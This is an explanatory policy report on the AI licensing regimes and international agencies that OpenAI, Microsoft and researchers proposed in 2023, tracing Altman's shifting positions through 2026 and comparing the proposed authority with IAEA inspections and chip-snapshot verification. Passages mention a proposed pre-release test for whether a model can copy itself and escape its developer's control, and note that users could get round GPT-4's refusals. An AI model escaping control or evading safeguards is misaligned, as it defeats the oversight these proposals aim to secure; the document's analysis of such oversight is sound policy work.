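# The AI licensing regimes and new agencies that frontier developers proposed in 2023

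## What was proposed in 2023, and how licensing differs from other regulation

Between May and July 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models asked governments to regulate those models. Several of the proposals included a licence, which is government permission that a firm must obtain before it starts an activity and that the government can later withdraw. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wanted a US agency that could grant and withdraw licences, and an international agency for much stronger future systems. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published its own blueprint. A group of researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote a longer and more cautious paper. Congress did not enact any of these proposals.

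The immediate background to the proposals was GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 (Guzman 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). ChatGPT had already set off what Semafor described as a race among technology companies (*OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Before release, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and used their findings to train it to refuse requests such as those for help making dangerous chemicals. The company admitted that users could still get round these refusals. No US law required this testing or specified a result that would keep the model off the market.

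On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House (2023), the companies were asked to act consistently with two voluntary government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) reminded the firms that existing law bound them and said that she and President Biden would support new legislation. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, saw no immediate sign of sweeping AI rules from Congress, although European lawmakers were writing some. US agencies had promised to use existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. The law firm Pillsbury listed the main efforts in Congress that spring, including a bill that Senator Chuck Schumer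 was still drafting and a bill for a general regulator of digital platforms, which two senators reintroduced on 18 May.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the first of the proposals in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Six days later OpenAI published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), and three days after that Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023). *Frontier AI Regulation*, a research paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), followed in July. It has 24 authors and carries a notice that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it, so it is better evidence of what some people inside the companies thought than of company policy.

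| Date in 2023 | Source | Proposal in one line |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Altman's Senate testimony | A US agency that licenses powerful AI models |
| 22 May | OpenAI | An international authority to inspect work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond present systems |
| 25 May | Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models, and "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues | Safety standards, reporting to government, and enforcement that might include licences |

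### Models, weights and compute

GPT-4 is a foundation model, meaning that it is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. Earlier ideas about AI regulation focused on narrower systems. A program that sorts malignant tumours from benign ones, or good credit risks from bad, has one use, and the hospital or bank that uses it already answers to a regulator. A foundation model might be used in either place, or in thousands of others. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares such models with electricity, since governments regulate both electricity and the appliances that run on it. (Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote the July 2023 paper, which has 24 authors.) This range of uses is roughly why the 2023 proposals would regulate the model itself and not only its uses.

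Training produces the model. To train GPT-4, OpenAI used a learning algorithm that adjusted the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word in a vast body of text. OpenAI then used human feedback to steer the model towards what users want and away from fulfilling certain requests. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model.

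A developer can deploy a model, meaning make it available to others, either by offering access while keeping the weights or by releasing the weights. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights and offered access through ChatGPT and an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's system and receive answers. A developer that keeps the weights can watch for abuse and cut a customer off, but it can do neither if the weights get out. In February 2023 Meta announced a model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. This is a problem for any scheme that depends on withdrawing permission, because a regulator can order a company to close a service but has no practical way to recall a file from everyone who has downloaded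 it.

In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished model was vastly cheaper. Far more people could therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one, and there were few enough developers for a regulator to identify them all.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. (FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.) Anderljung and colleagues mention 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, as probably more than any model had used by mid-2023. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Training on this scale takes a large datacentre, which is one reason datacentres appear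 in the proposals.

A compute threshold applies the rules to every model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Its great practical advantage is that developers can estimate the figure before training begins. It is less clear how well compute tracks danger. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's overall training error from models that used a ten-thousandth of the compute, but conceded that some abilities were still hard to predict. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) also point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that better algorithms let smaller models do what only larger ones could do before. A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated quickly.

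The alternative is a capability threshold, which applies the rules to models that can do specified things, such as help someone design a biological weapon. This targets the danger directly, but someone has to measure it, and Guha and colleagues found no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk. They also note that a model can gain abilities after its release, when users fine-tune it, find better ways of prompting it or connect it to other software. A regulator's decision to clear a model could therefore prove wrong within months.

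### From voluntary standards to licences

Governments have milder tools than licensing, and most industries are subject to several at once. The mildest is the voluntary standard, which a firm can ignore without breaking the law. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the White House urged the four chief executives to adopt. It is meant to help organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Department of Commerce, completed it in January 2023 after a year and a half of work with government agencies, civil society groups and technology companies.

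Registration requires people to tell the government that something exists, but not to wait for approval. Car owners, for example, register their cars, which the authorities can trace by a unique identification number. In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a similar national registry for the largest AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, training data and known risks, and which tests they had run, but they would not have to pass any test. The aim was to let officials see what was being built before anyone decided what further rules it needed.

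Reporting rules require companies to provide information on an ongoing basis. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, American companies with publicly traded shares must publish specified financial information every quarter and every year. Guha and colleagues use the word "disclosure" only for duties of this kind, which are owed to the public. Other reports go to an agency first. Makers of medical devices, for example, must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a similar duty for AI developers, who were told to notify the government of training runs above a set size and to share the results of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see what harm it can do. The order did not specify which attacks to try. The Trump administration repealed it in January 2025.

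A report is still the firm's own account of itself. In an audit, someone outside the firm checks that account, as an outside accountant checks a company's books. Guha and colleagues doubted in 2024 that any US agency was well placed to audit AI systems or had the resources to do so. Private auditors raise a long-standing concern about whether they are independent of the firms they examine.

Another approach is to punish firms after they break the rules. A supervisory authority, a public body with power to investigate and punish, enforces the law. In insider trading, for example, nobody needs the regulator's consent before buying shares, but a trader who uses inside information risks a fine, a published finding or prison. The weakness of this approach is that the authority has to notice the breach and act on it. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must record their results in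 a federal database, and late reporting can bring fines of thousands of dollars a day. Yet Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of the sampled trials were in violation, while officials were reluctant to punish anyone.

Under a licensing regime, an activity is illegal until the government permits it. A company that wants to sell a new vaccine in the United States must send the FDA its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label, then wait while the agency reviews them and, in some cases, inspects the manufacturer. Selling the vaccine before the FDA approves it is an offence, even if the vaccine is perfectly safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company may not sell, whereas under a system of penalties it would go unpunished, because the authority has to show that something went wrong.

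Harm that no fine could repair is a strong reason to require permission in advance, and it is the reason Anderljung and colleagues give for considering licences. But licensing delays safe products along with dangerous ones, and the agency must know what evidence to ask for. Hadfield doubts that it would, because drug developers can draw on established science to know which risks to look for and how to run and analyse a trial, whereas red-teaming of AI models is largely ad hoc and changes with each generation of models. The comparison with medicines, made both at the Senate hearing and in the July paper, depends on a body of test methods that AI did not have in 2023 and, according to Hadfield, still lacked in early 2026.

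An AI licence could be required to train a model (a development licence) or to make it widely available (a deployment licence). Drug approval is closer to a deployment licence, because it governs sale. If a company needed only a deployment licence, it could train any model without permission, and thieves could steal the weights before any official had examined the model.

Official names don't reliably show which regulatory tool a government is using. Under American law, the Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs a product's costs and benefits before agreeing to do so, which makes the registration a licence in effect. Hadfield's registry would give the government some of the same power. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. It could not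 refuse a model for failing a safety test, however, because there would be no test.

This ambiguity arose in the United States in 2026. That February, Hadfield wrote that the country had no registration regime specific to AI. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to share models with federal evaluators. A Hoover Institution paper notes that the order expressly says it should not be read as mandatory licensing. Later that month, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay, argued that the order had created a licensing regime in practice. By then the government had temporarily revoked public access to Fable, a model from Anthropic, and OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. A developer that cannot release a model over official objections in effect needs approval,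 as a licence applicant does, but no one has published the conditions for getting it.

It is safer to compare the proposals by what triggers the rules, what the developer must then do, to whom it answers, and what happens on a breach than by their labels. A company that wants to sell a new vaccine must give the FDA evidence, and may not sell the vaccine without approval. A company whose shares trade publicly must report regularly to investors and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can revoke the company's registration and so end public trading in its stock. For AI models, all of these questions were open in 2023. The trigger might be a quantity of compute or a dangerous ability, and the duty might begin before training or only at release. The regulator might be an existing agency, a new one or an international inspectorate, and it might have the power only to impose fines or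 also to shut a model down.

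## Sam Altman's call for a US agency that licenses powerful models

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would set up a new agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". This was one of four versions of the idea that he and OpenAI put to the US government in just over five weeks, and the only one that included an agency. Critics were still quoting his answer two years later.

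### Four versions of the proposal

Altman's written testimony was the mildest version of his proposal. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Under that wording, Congress could have chosen registration alone and given nobody the power to refuse a model. He didn't say who would issue licences. He also wanted companies to test their models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. Various experts and organisations would keep the safety standards up to date.

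Altman went further at the hearing, partly because the senators prompted him. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he opened by suggesting "licensing and testing requirements" and did not mention registration. Others raised the idea of an agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, told Senator Dick Durbin that the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI. Senator Lindsey Graham then pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should issue the licences and be able to revoke them.

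Soon afterwards Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules they would impose as "queen or king for a day". This time Altman brought up the agency himself and put it first. He would also write safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, and a model would have to pass these tests before release. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit whether models met the standards.

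On 12 June OpenAI sent a more detailed proposal to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Developers might have to disclose large training runs to the government and obtain a licence before creating a model stronger than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might then have to assess the model's risks before release and adopt the best available security. The government could also license the companies that supply computing power, to help enforce the other rules. OpenAI phrased almost all of this as something the government "could" do, and again named no agency.

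Ten days later Altman (2023) answered senators' follow-up questions in writing. His *Questions for the Record* repeated much of the NTIA comment nearly word for word but dropped the licensing of computing suppliers. Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release, but Altman had no fixed list. He said an internal safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than their predecessors. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. A company can judge its own products this way, but an agency that refused a licence on the same basis would struggle to defend its decision in court.

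| Version | What developers would need | When | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, written testimony | A licence or registration | For development and release | Not named |
| Senate Judiciary Committee, Altman's oral answers | A licence, safety tests and independent audits | Tests before release | A new US agency |
| OpenAI, NTIA comment | Registration of training runs and a licence to create a model | Before training, with further duties before release | Not named |
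| Altman, written answers | Registration, disclosure and a licence | Risk assessment before release | Not named |

Even within the hearing, Altman varied on when a model would have to meet the standards. He told Kennedy that a model should pass its tests before deployment, but he told Senator Josh Hawley that what mattered was standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Nobody can test a model before it exists, so he may have meant rules for the developer, or tests on the previous model. The NTIA comment is clearer, because a licence "to create" a model would cover development and let the government step in before there were any weights to steal.

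### Which models would need a licence

Senator Jon Ossoff told Altman that any law would have to define what it regulated, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman replied that the easiest rule would be a compute threshold. Regulators would have to adjust it over time, and might lower it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He said he would prefer a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that could help create novel biological agents, and a model that could persuade or manipulate people or influence their beliefs.

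The abilities Altman listed for Ossoff would determine whether a model needed a licence. A model that needed one would also have to pass a test for self-replication, his example to Kennedy, before release. A developer would want to know whether its model needed a licence before spending tens of millions of dollars on training, but with a capability threshold it could only guess.

The persuasion threshold is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as the field approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yet he had already told Hawley that AI models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. Marcus then cited an unpublished study in which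 opinionated language models changed their users' views. If the models of 2023 could already do this, a threshold based on influencing beliefs would have covered GPT-4 and probably many smaller models too. The biological threshold is much more consistent with exempting existing systems.

In June OpenAI replaced these examples with a moving threshold. Developers might need a licence for highly capable models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". They could build models up to that level without a licence, and the threshold would rise as stronger models were shown to be safe.

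This neatly solves the problem of outdated thresholds, but it treats safety as if it depended only on capability. In his written testimony, Altman gave other reasons for thinking GPT-4 was safe enough to release. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests and monitored its own services for misuse. A model with the same abilities but neither protection would be more dangerous, yet it would also fall below the threshold.

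Altman wanted the threshold to spare startups, independent researchers and open-source projects (in this debate, usually those that let anyone download their model's weights). But he told Ossoff that there might still need to be "some rules" for them, and he reminded Senator Peter Welch that a smaller model could also cause great harm.

### How the senators responded

Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". The agency had supporters in both parties. Graham, a Republican, called a licence the simplest approach. Welch, a Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency". He had introduced a bill for a digital commission while in the House of Representatives. Senator Cory Booker, also a Democrat, noted that several federal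 agencies regulate cars. When Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for relying on existing regulators, Senator Chris Coons replied that they lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need.

Other senators raised more detailed doubts about how an agency would work. Hirono could not imagine a licensing scheme that covered AI's vast range of uses. She also said the government could make companies label AI-generated images without licensing anyone, and Altman agreed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, had spent most of his career in law enforcement. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

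Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, distrusted the idea because, he said, agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the developers in federal court. Altman asked whether they couldn't already do so, and said clearer laws would be good. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, since they can take a decade or more.

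Hawley's alternative has the advantage that no official needs to predict which models will be dangerous. It would probably work well for someone who loses money after bad advice from a chatbot. It would do much less about a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because the damage could exceed what the developer could pay. Altman wanted licences for that kind of case, so the two ideas could coexist.

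Nobody at the hearing discussed what a licence would cost or how long the agency could take to decide, both of which would matter a great deal to OpenAI's competitors.

### Whether licences would shut out rivals

Within days of the hearing, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee objected to OpenAI's proposal in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He wrote that a licensing regime could "cement the dominance of industry incumbents like Google and OpenAI" because startups would find it harder to create their own foundation models. He suggested that Congress wait a year or two and meanwhile fund research into the harms that AI might cause.

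Marcus shared this worry, although he supported licensing and wanted a safety review like the one that new medicines go through. He told the senators that regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, could produce rules that did little except "keep out the little players".

Altman had raised the same danger a moment earlier. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that one danger of an agency was a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." OpenAI also asked the NTIA to limit any new rules carefully so that everyone could still compete. In short, OpenAI's reply to Lee is that small and open-source developers would fall below the threshold.

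For that to be true, the threshold would have to stay above what small developers can build and still cover every model dangerous enough to need a licence. This gets harder as training gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $80 million to train, and better chips and algorithms halve the cost each year. Three years later, a company could produce the same ability for $10 million. If the regulator lowers the compute threshold to keep up, as Altman said it might, companies spending $10 million will need licences. If it leaves the threshold alone, those companies can build dangerous models without a licence.

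A capability threshold wouldn't need the same adjustment, but it would just as surely cover the smaller company. It might even cost small developers more at first, since they would have to test their models to find out whether they were exempt.

The reply is therefore fairly convincing where most startups are concerned, at least for some years. Many of them were building products on top of models from OpenAI and others, and would not have needed a licence to do so. Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies could afford to train the most advanced models anyway.

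It is much less convincing for a company that wants to overtake OpenAI, the kind of competitor a dominant firm has most reason to fear. Such a company would eventually have to cross the threshold. A $2 million application would add little to the cost of an $80 million model, but a year's wait might leave the model out of date before anyone could buy it. OpenAI would also have to wait to release its new models, but it could meanwhile keep selling GPT-4, which Altman's proposal would have left unlicensed. The moving baseline in the June comment would reduce this advantage, because a newcomer could match GPT-4 without a licence and earn some money before trying to surpass it.

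Incumbents might also benefit from the choice of tests. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for GPT-4. Few others were available in 2023, but a newcomer with a different approach to safety could have had to pass tests designed around a competitor's methods.

Open-source developers face a harder limit. OpenAI suggested that licence holders might have to adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of them, so it might be unable to meet these conditions however much it spends. Open-source models could continue below the threshold but might have no legal way to exceed it. That may be the right policy if models above the threshold are dangerous enough, but it is a serious restriction, and Altman's remark to Ossoff that "we don't want to stop our open-source community" gives little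 indication of it.

The effects of a licence are weak evidence of why Altman asked for one. OpenAI would have had to submit its own future models to the agency, and a sincere proposal can protect the firm that makes it. The suspicion has still lasted. In September 2026, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic's support for some regulation could favour the leading companies over smaller ones.

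### OpenAI's position since 2023

Congress created no agency, and the next prominent bill came from California. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. The bill did not require licences, so in that respect it was milder than what Altman had proposed to Kennedy. OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to the sponsor that the bill would slow innovation and could drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

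Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a national agency. But no federal licensing bill was close to becoming law, so the practical choice in 2024 was between California's rules and hardly any rules.

Altman changed his position more sharply on 8 May 2025, when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2023 an agency to license powerful models had been "number one" on his list. According to giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, he now warned that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful systems would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes the target of that remark more broadly, as proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release. On either account, Altman was rejecting something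 he had recommended two years before. He was unenthusiastic even about having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for AI, saying, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

His stated reason was competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, asked how far behind China was, and Altman answered that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". He said the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" to keep that lead, as Fortune (2025) reported. In 2023 he had told Welch that one risk of an agency was a slowdown that let China move ahead, but he supported the agency anyway.

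Politics had changed as well. Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by attacking European regulation and President Biden's executive order, and called for a light touch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the new mood. This guess would explain why Altman went from one end of the debate to the other, when a narrower lead over China might have justified only a faster licensing process.

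The reversal also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI wanted licences to keep rivals out, because the company gave up on them rather easily. It may have decided that licences would hurt OpenAI more than its competitors, or that the new Congress would never pass them.

In June 2026, Altman still opposed government approval of models before release and was urging lawmakers to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026). In late July he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026).

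By early September the government had reviewed OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, under a voluntary scheme. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for its cybersecurity abilities. Altman told Axios that the review was optional, "but we of course did it". He also said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework". He said it had not done so because the technology moved fast and it was hard to regulate "the right things" without slowing innovation.

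On 9 September 2026 OpenAI again asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" because, he said, AI had reached "a new chapter" in its capabilities that demanded new policy. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presented this as a reversal. The company's requests to Congress included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

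OpenAI backed this up by supporting particular measures. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that one of its senior executives endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described the company as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, which had heard Altman's "disastrous" remark. The company had also become friendlier to state laws. It now supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which emphasise transparency and public reporting, and Lehane promised to keep backing state bills until Congress acts.

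How close this brings OpenAI to its 2023 proposal depends largely on how the "gates" work. If the law forbids a company to release a model until it passes an evaluation, and a government agency decides whether it has passed, then the gate is in effect a deployment licence. Altman would have returned to the position he took with Kennedy and abandoned his position of June 2026. If a private assessor or the developer itself decides, he can support the gate and still oppose government approval. The safety tests and independent audits that he recommended in 2023 have returned, along with the capability threshold that he preferred to a count of FLOP, but Stanciuc's list of requests includes neither a licence nor an agency that could revoke one.

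Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that, less than a week after Lehane's statement, Altman said OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress. OpenAI can drop that promise at any time, and other developers competing with it never made the same promise. A licensing agency could have held OpenAI and its competitors to the same conditions.

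## OpenAI's proposal for an international agency to oversee superintelligence

The agency that Altman described to the Senate could have regulated OpenAI's American competitors, but not a developer in China. Six days after the hearing, he addressed this gap in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post for OpenAI written with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international authority to oversee AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the world's largest corporations.

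### What OpenAI proposed in May 2023

The founders wanted the leading AI projects to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could create a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to limit how much frontier AI capabilities grow each year.

A joint project would remove much of the pressure to race if every serious competitor joined. It would also put the most powerful technology under one management, and the founders did not say which governments would control it.

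A yearly cap on capability growth would let the companies stay separate, but it would require a way to measure capability, and OpenAI offered none in 2023. Compute is the obvious substitute, but a cap on compute would also have to account for better algorithms. If a treaty let training compute double each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, effective compute would grow sixfold. To limit that growth to a doubling, the treaty would have to cut training compute by a third every year. Its drafters would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and companies have good reason to keep that secret.

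The wording of a cap would also determine who benefited from it. OpenAI wrote of growth "at the frontier", so developers behind the leader could presumably advance faster until they caught up. If the cap instead limited each developer's growth, the leader would keep its advantage indefinitely, and China would have little reason to sign.

The founders rejected a complete halt to superintelligence, partly because it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and even that might fail. A cap needs much of the same surveillance, since a developer that ignored the cap could pull ahead of the others. But companies would have less reason to cheat on a cap than on a halt, because they could keep building.

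The post's best-known suggestion was "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency). This authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict how widely developers deployed their systems and set the level of security they had to keep. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable.

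These are strong powers. An authority that can restrict "degrees of deployment" can presumably keep a system inside the company that built it, which amounts to refusing a deployment licence. It is less clear whether the authority could stop a company from training the system.

Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the future agency's requirements, and individual countries would then impose them, before any international body existed. This would let everyone try out the methods, but whoever moved first would bear costs that competitors avoided. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless defend starting with domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that American limits would slow Chinese developers too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal. That is plausible while Chinese developers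 depend on American work, but less so once they make most of their own advances. The same group's *AI 2040*, published shortly before, put international coordination ahead of serious domestic regulation.

The authority would deal only with existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or a permanent disaster on that scale. Countries would decide other matters for themselves, including "what an AI should be allowed to say". This limit makes an agreement more plausible, since the United States and China could cooperate against a shared danger without settling their differences over censorship. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the authority would not have covered the products the company was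 then selling.

The founders called the proposal a starting point, and it omits most of what a treaty would have to contain. They did not say which states would belong, or whether a treaty would establish the authority. They named no penalty for a developer that hid a project or a state that refused inspectors. Inspectors would see some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, but OpenAI suggested no way of protecting those secrets. OpenAI wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange it.

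### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's power to inspect comes mainly from agreements with individual states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must each conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all their nuclear material. The treaty does not require such agreements from the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

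A state with a safeguards agreement declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA design information about its plants. From then on it reports every significant change. Inspectors check these reports much as an auditor checks the stock of a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 102 kg, 8 kg are missing, which is the amount of plutonium at which the IAEA says the possibility of a bomb can't be excluded. No measurement is exact, so small discrepancies are normal, and inspectors have to judge whether a gap is too large to be measurement error.

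IAEA inspectors count and weigh items and take samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. These methods are good at catching a state that diverts declared nuclear material, but they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them look for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

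When the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot resolve a serious discrepancy, the matter goes to its 35-state Board of Governors. The board can find a state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. The Council's five permanent members, the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, can each veto sanctions.

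North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation may not stop it without enforcement. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 1993 the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but did not impose sanctions, and in 2006 the country tested a nuclear weapon.

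National regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States, license nuclear reactors. The IAEA does not, and although it publishes safety standards, states are mostly free to ignore them. The authority OpenAI proposed would therefore have been considerably more powerful than the agency it was named after.

| | IAEA | OpenAI's 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its statute, the 1970 treaty and agreements with states | Not specified |
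| What inspectors examine | Nuclear material and the places that hold it | AI systems, with compute and energy use as clues |
| Safety standards | Mostly advisory | Compulsory above the threshold |
| Control over use | Cannot license or close a reactor | Can restrict deployment |
| Response to a breach | Referral to the Security Council | Not specified |

### What inspectors would count instead of uranium

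Nuclear specialists soon questioned the comparison. In June 2023 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Ian Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. The IAEA's accounting depends on a scarce physical material that every nuclear bomb requires, but an AI model is a file, so inspectors would need to track something else.

Advanced chips are the best candidate for tracking. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A regulator could record each chip as it left the factory and periodically check that it was still where its owner said. The register would have gaps at first, because companies bought many chips before any register existed and smugglers have got some into China despite American export controls.

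Energy use could help inspectors find an undeclared datacentre. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes. That is hard to hide from an electricity company, though a government could hide it from foreigners. Inspectors also could not tell from energy use what the chips were doing, since the same datacentre can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

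Inspectors can learn more from uranium than from chips. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself. A chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or a harmless one, so inspectors would have to examine the training run.

Yonadav Shavit described a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records detailed enough to prove which training run had produced those weights. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large stock in secret.

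Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a company used 5% of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors picked 60 at random, the chance that none of the 60 was used in the run would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. Inspectors would therefore catch the company about 95% of the time, assuming that it has not tampered with the snapshots and that they know about all its chips.

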